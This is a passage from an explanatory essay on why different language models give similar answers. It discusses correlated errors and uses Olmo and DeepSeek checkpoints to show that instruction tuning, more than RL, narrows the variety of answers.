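Shared mistakes would matter more than shared trees. Suppose three models are each right 80% of the time and a user takes the majority answer. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority is right 80% of the time, no better than one model. Average scores can't distinguish these cases, because two models that each solve 80% of problems may fail on the same ones or different ones. Nearly every model scored zero on the finance and legal tasks in GDPx,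 but they may have made different errors.

### How much of this comes from reinforcement learning?

Released models differ in too many ways for us to tell from their scores what causes their strengths and weaknesses. Claude's relative strength on agent tests could come from Anthropic's RL environments, from mid-training on records of agents at work, or from tools that suit those particular tests. Its weakness on video could come from less visual data in pre-training. Raman and colleagues' production functions can't separate these causes either, because they combine all of them with a company's staff and equipment.

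There is better evidence about where the shared answers come from, because some developers publish a version of their model after each stage. Parikh gave his 96 prompts to four versions of Olmo 3.1 with 32 billion parameters, 20 times each:

| Version | Score against the 105 models (bits) | Share of answers that match the most popular one |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.88 | 23% |
| After instruction tuning | 2.44 | 54% |
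| After DPO | 2.18 | 58% |
| After RL | 2.15 | 57% |

Instruction tuning brought the model's answers much closer to those of the other models, and RL made almost no difference. The same was true of a smaller Olmo 3. In Tülu 3, another open model, DPO and RL moved the answers slightly further from the other models'. Part of the large change from instruction tuning comes from the model learning to answer the question at all.

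To check this, Parikh looked at the probabilities that the base models gave to about six popular answers in each category. The most popular answer already had the highest probability in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. In the larger Olmo model, instruction tuning left that figure at 68% but raised the top answer's share of the probability. So the preference for oak was mostly there before post-training, and instruction tuning made the model give that answer more often. This fits Sutskever's view that pre-trained models are much the same, at least on simple questions like these.

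By contrast, the Olmo base model never chose "serendipity" in 199 valid attempts, but after instruction tuning it was the most common choice, at 14%. DPO lowered this to 7% and RL to 2%. The word appears in only 395 of 2.15 million instruction-tuning examples. In some of them, a simulated tool returns a random word, most often "serendipity". Parikh didn't test whether removing those examples would change the model's choice, so the connection is only plausible.

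Other researchers attribute the loss of variety to a different stage. Parikh cites Kirk and colleagues, who found that RLHF reduces the diversity of a model's output, and Liu, who traced most of the loss to preference training. These studies measured different things, and a model's favourite tree can stay the same while its essays become more alike. None of the open models is a leading commercial system, and the companies that build those systems may do far more RL.

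Two versions of DeepSeek-V3 show how much training after pre-training can change a commercial developer's model. DeepSeek made both from the same pre-trained base, but V3-0324, from March 2025, scored 1.61 bits and V3.2 scored 3.23, the third most unusual result in the census. V3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories, and V3.2 did so in only 7. When Parikh asked for the least random sampling, the gap narrowed to 1.48 against 2.03, so V3.2 differs mainly in how widely it samples and less in its favourite answers. Its new RL recipe may be responsible, but DeepSeek also trained V3.2 on more text before that RL, and the census can't separate the two effects.
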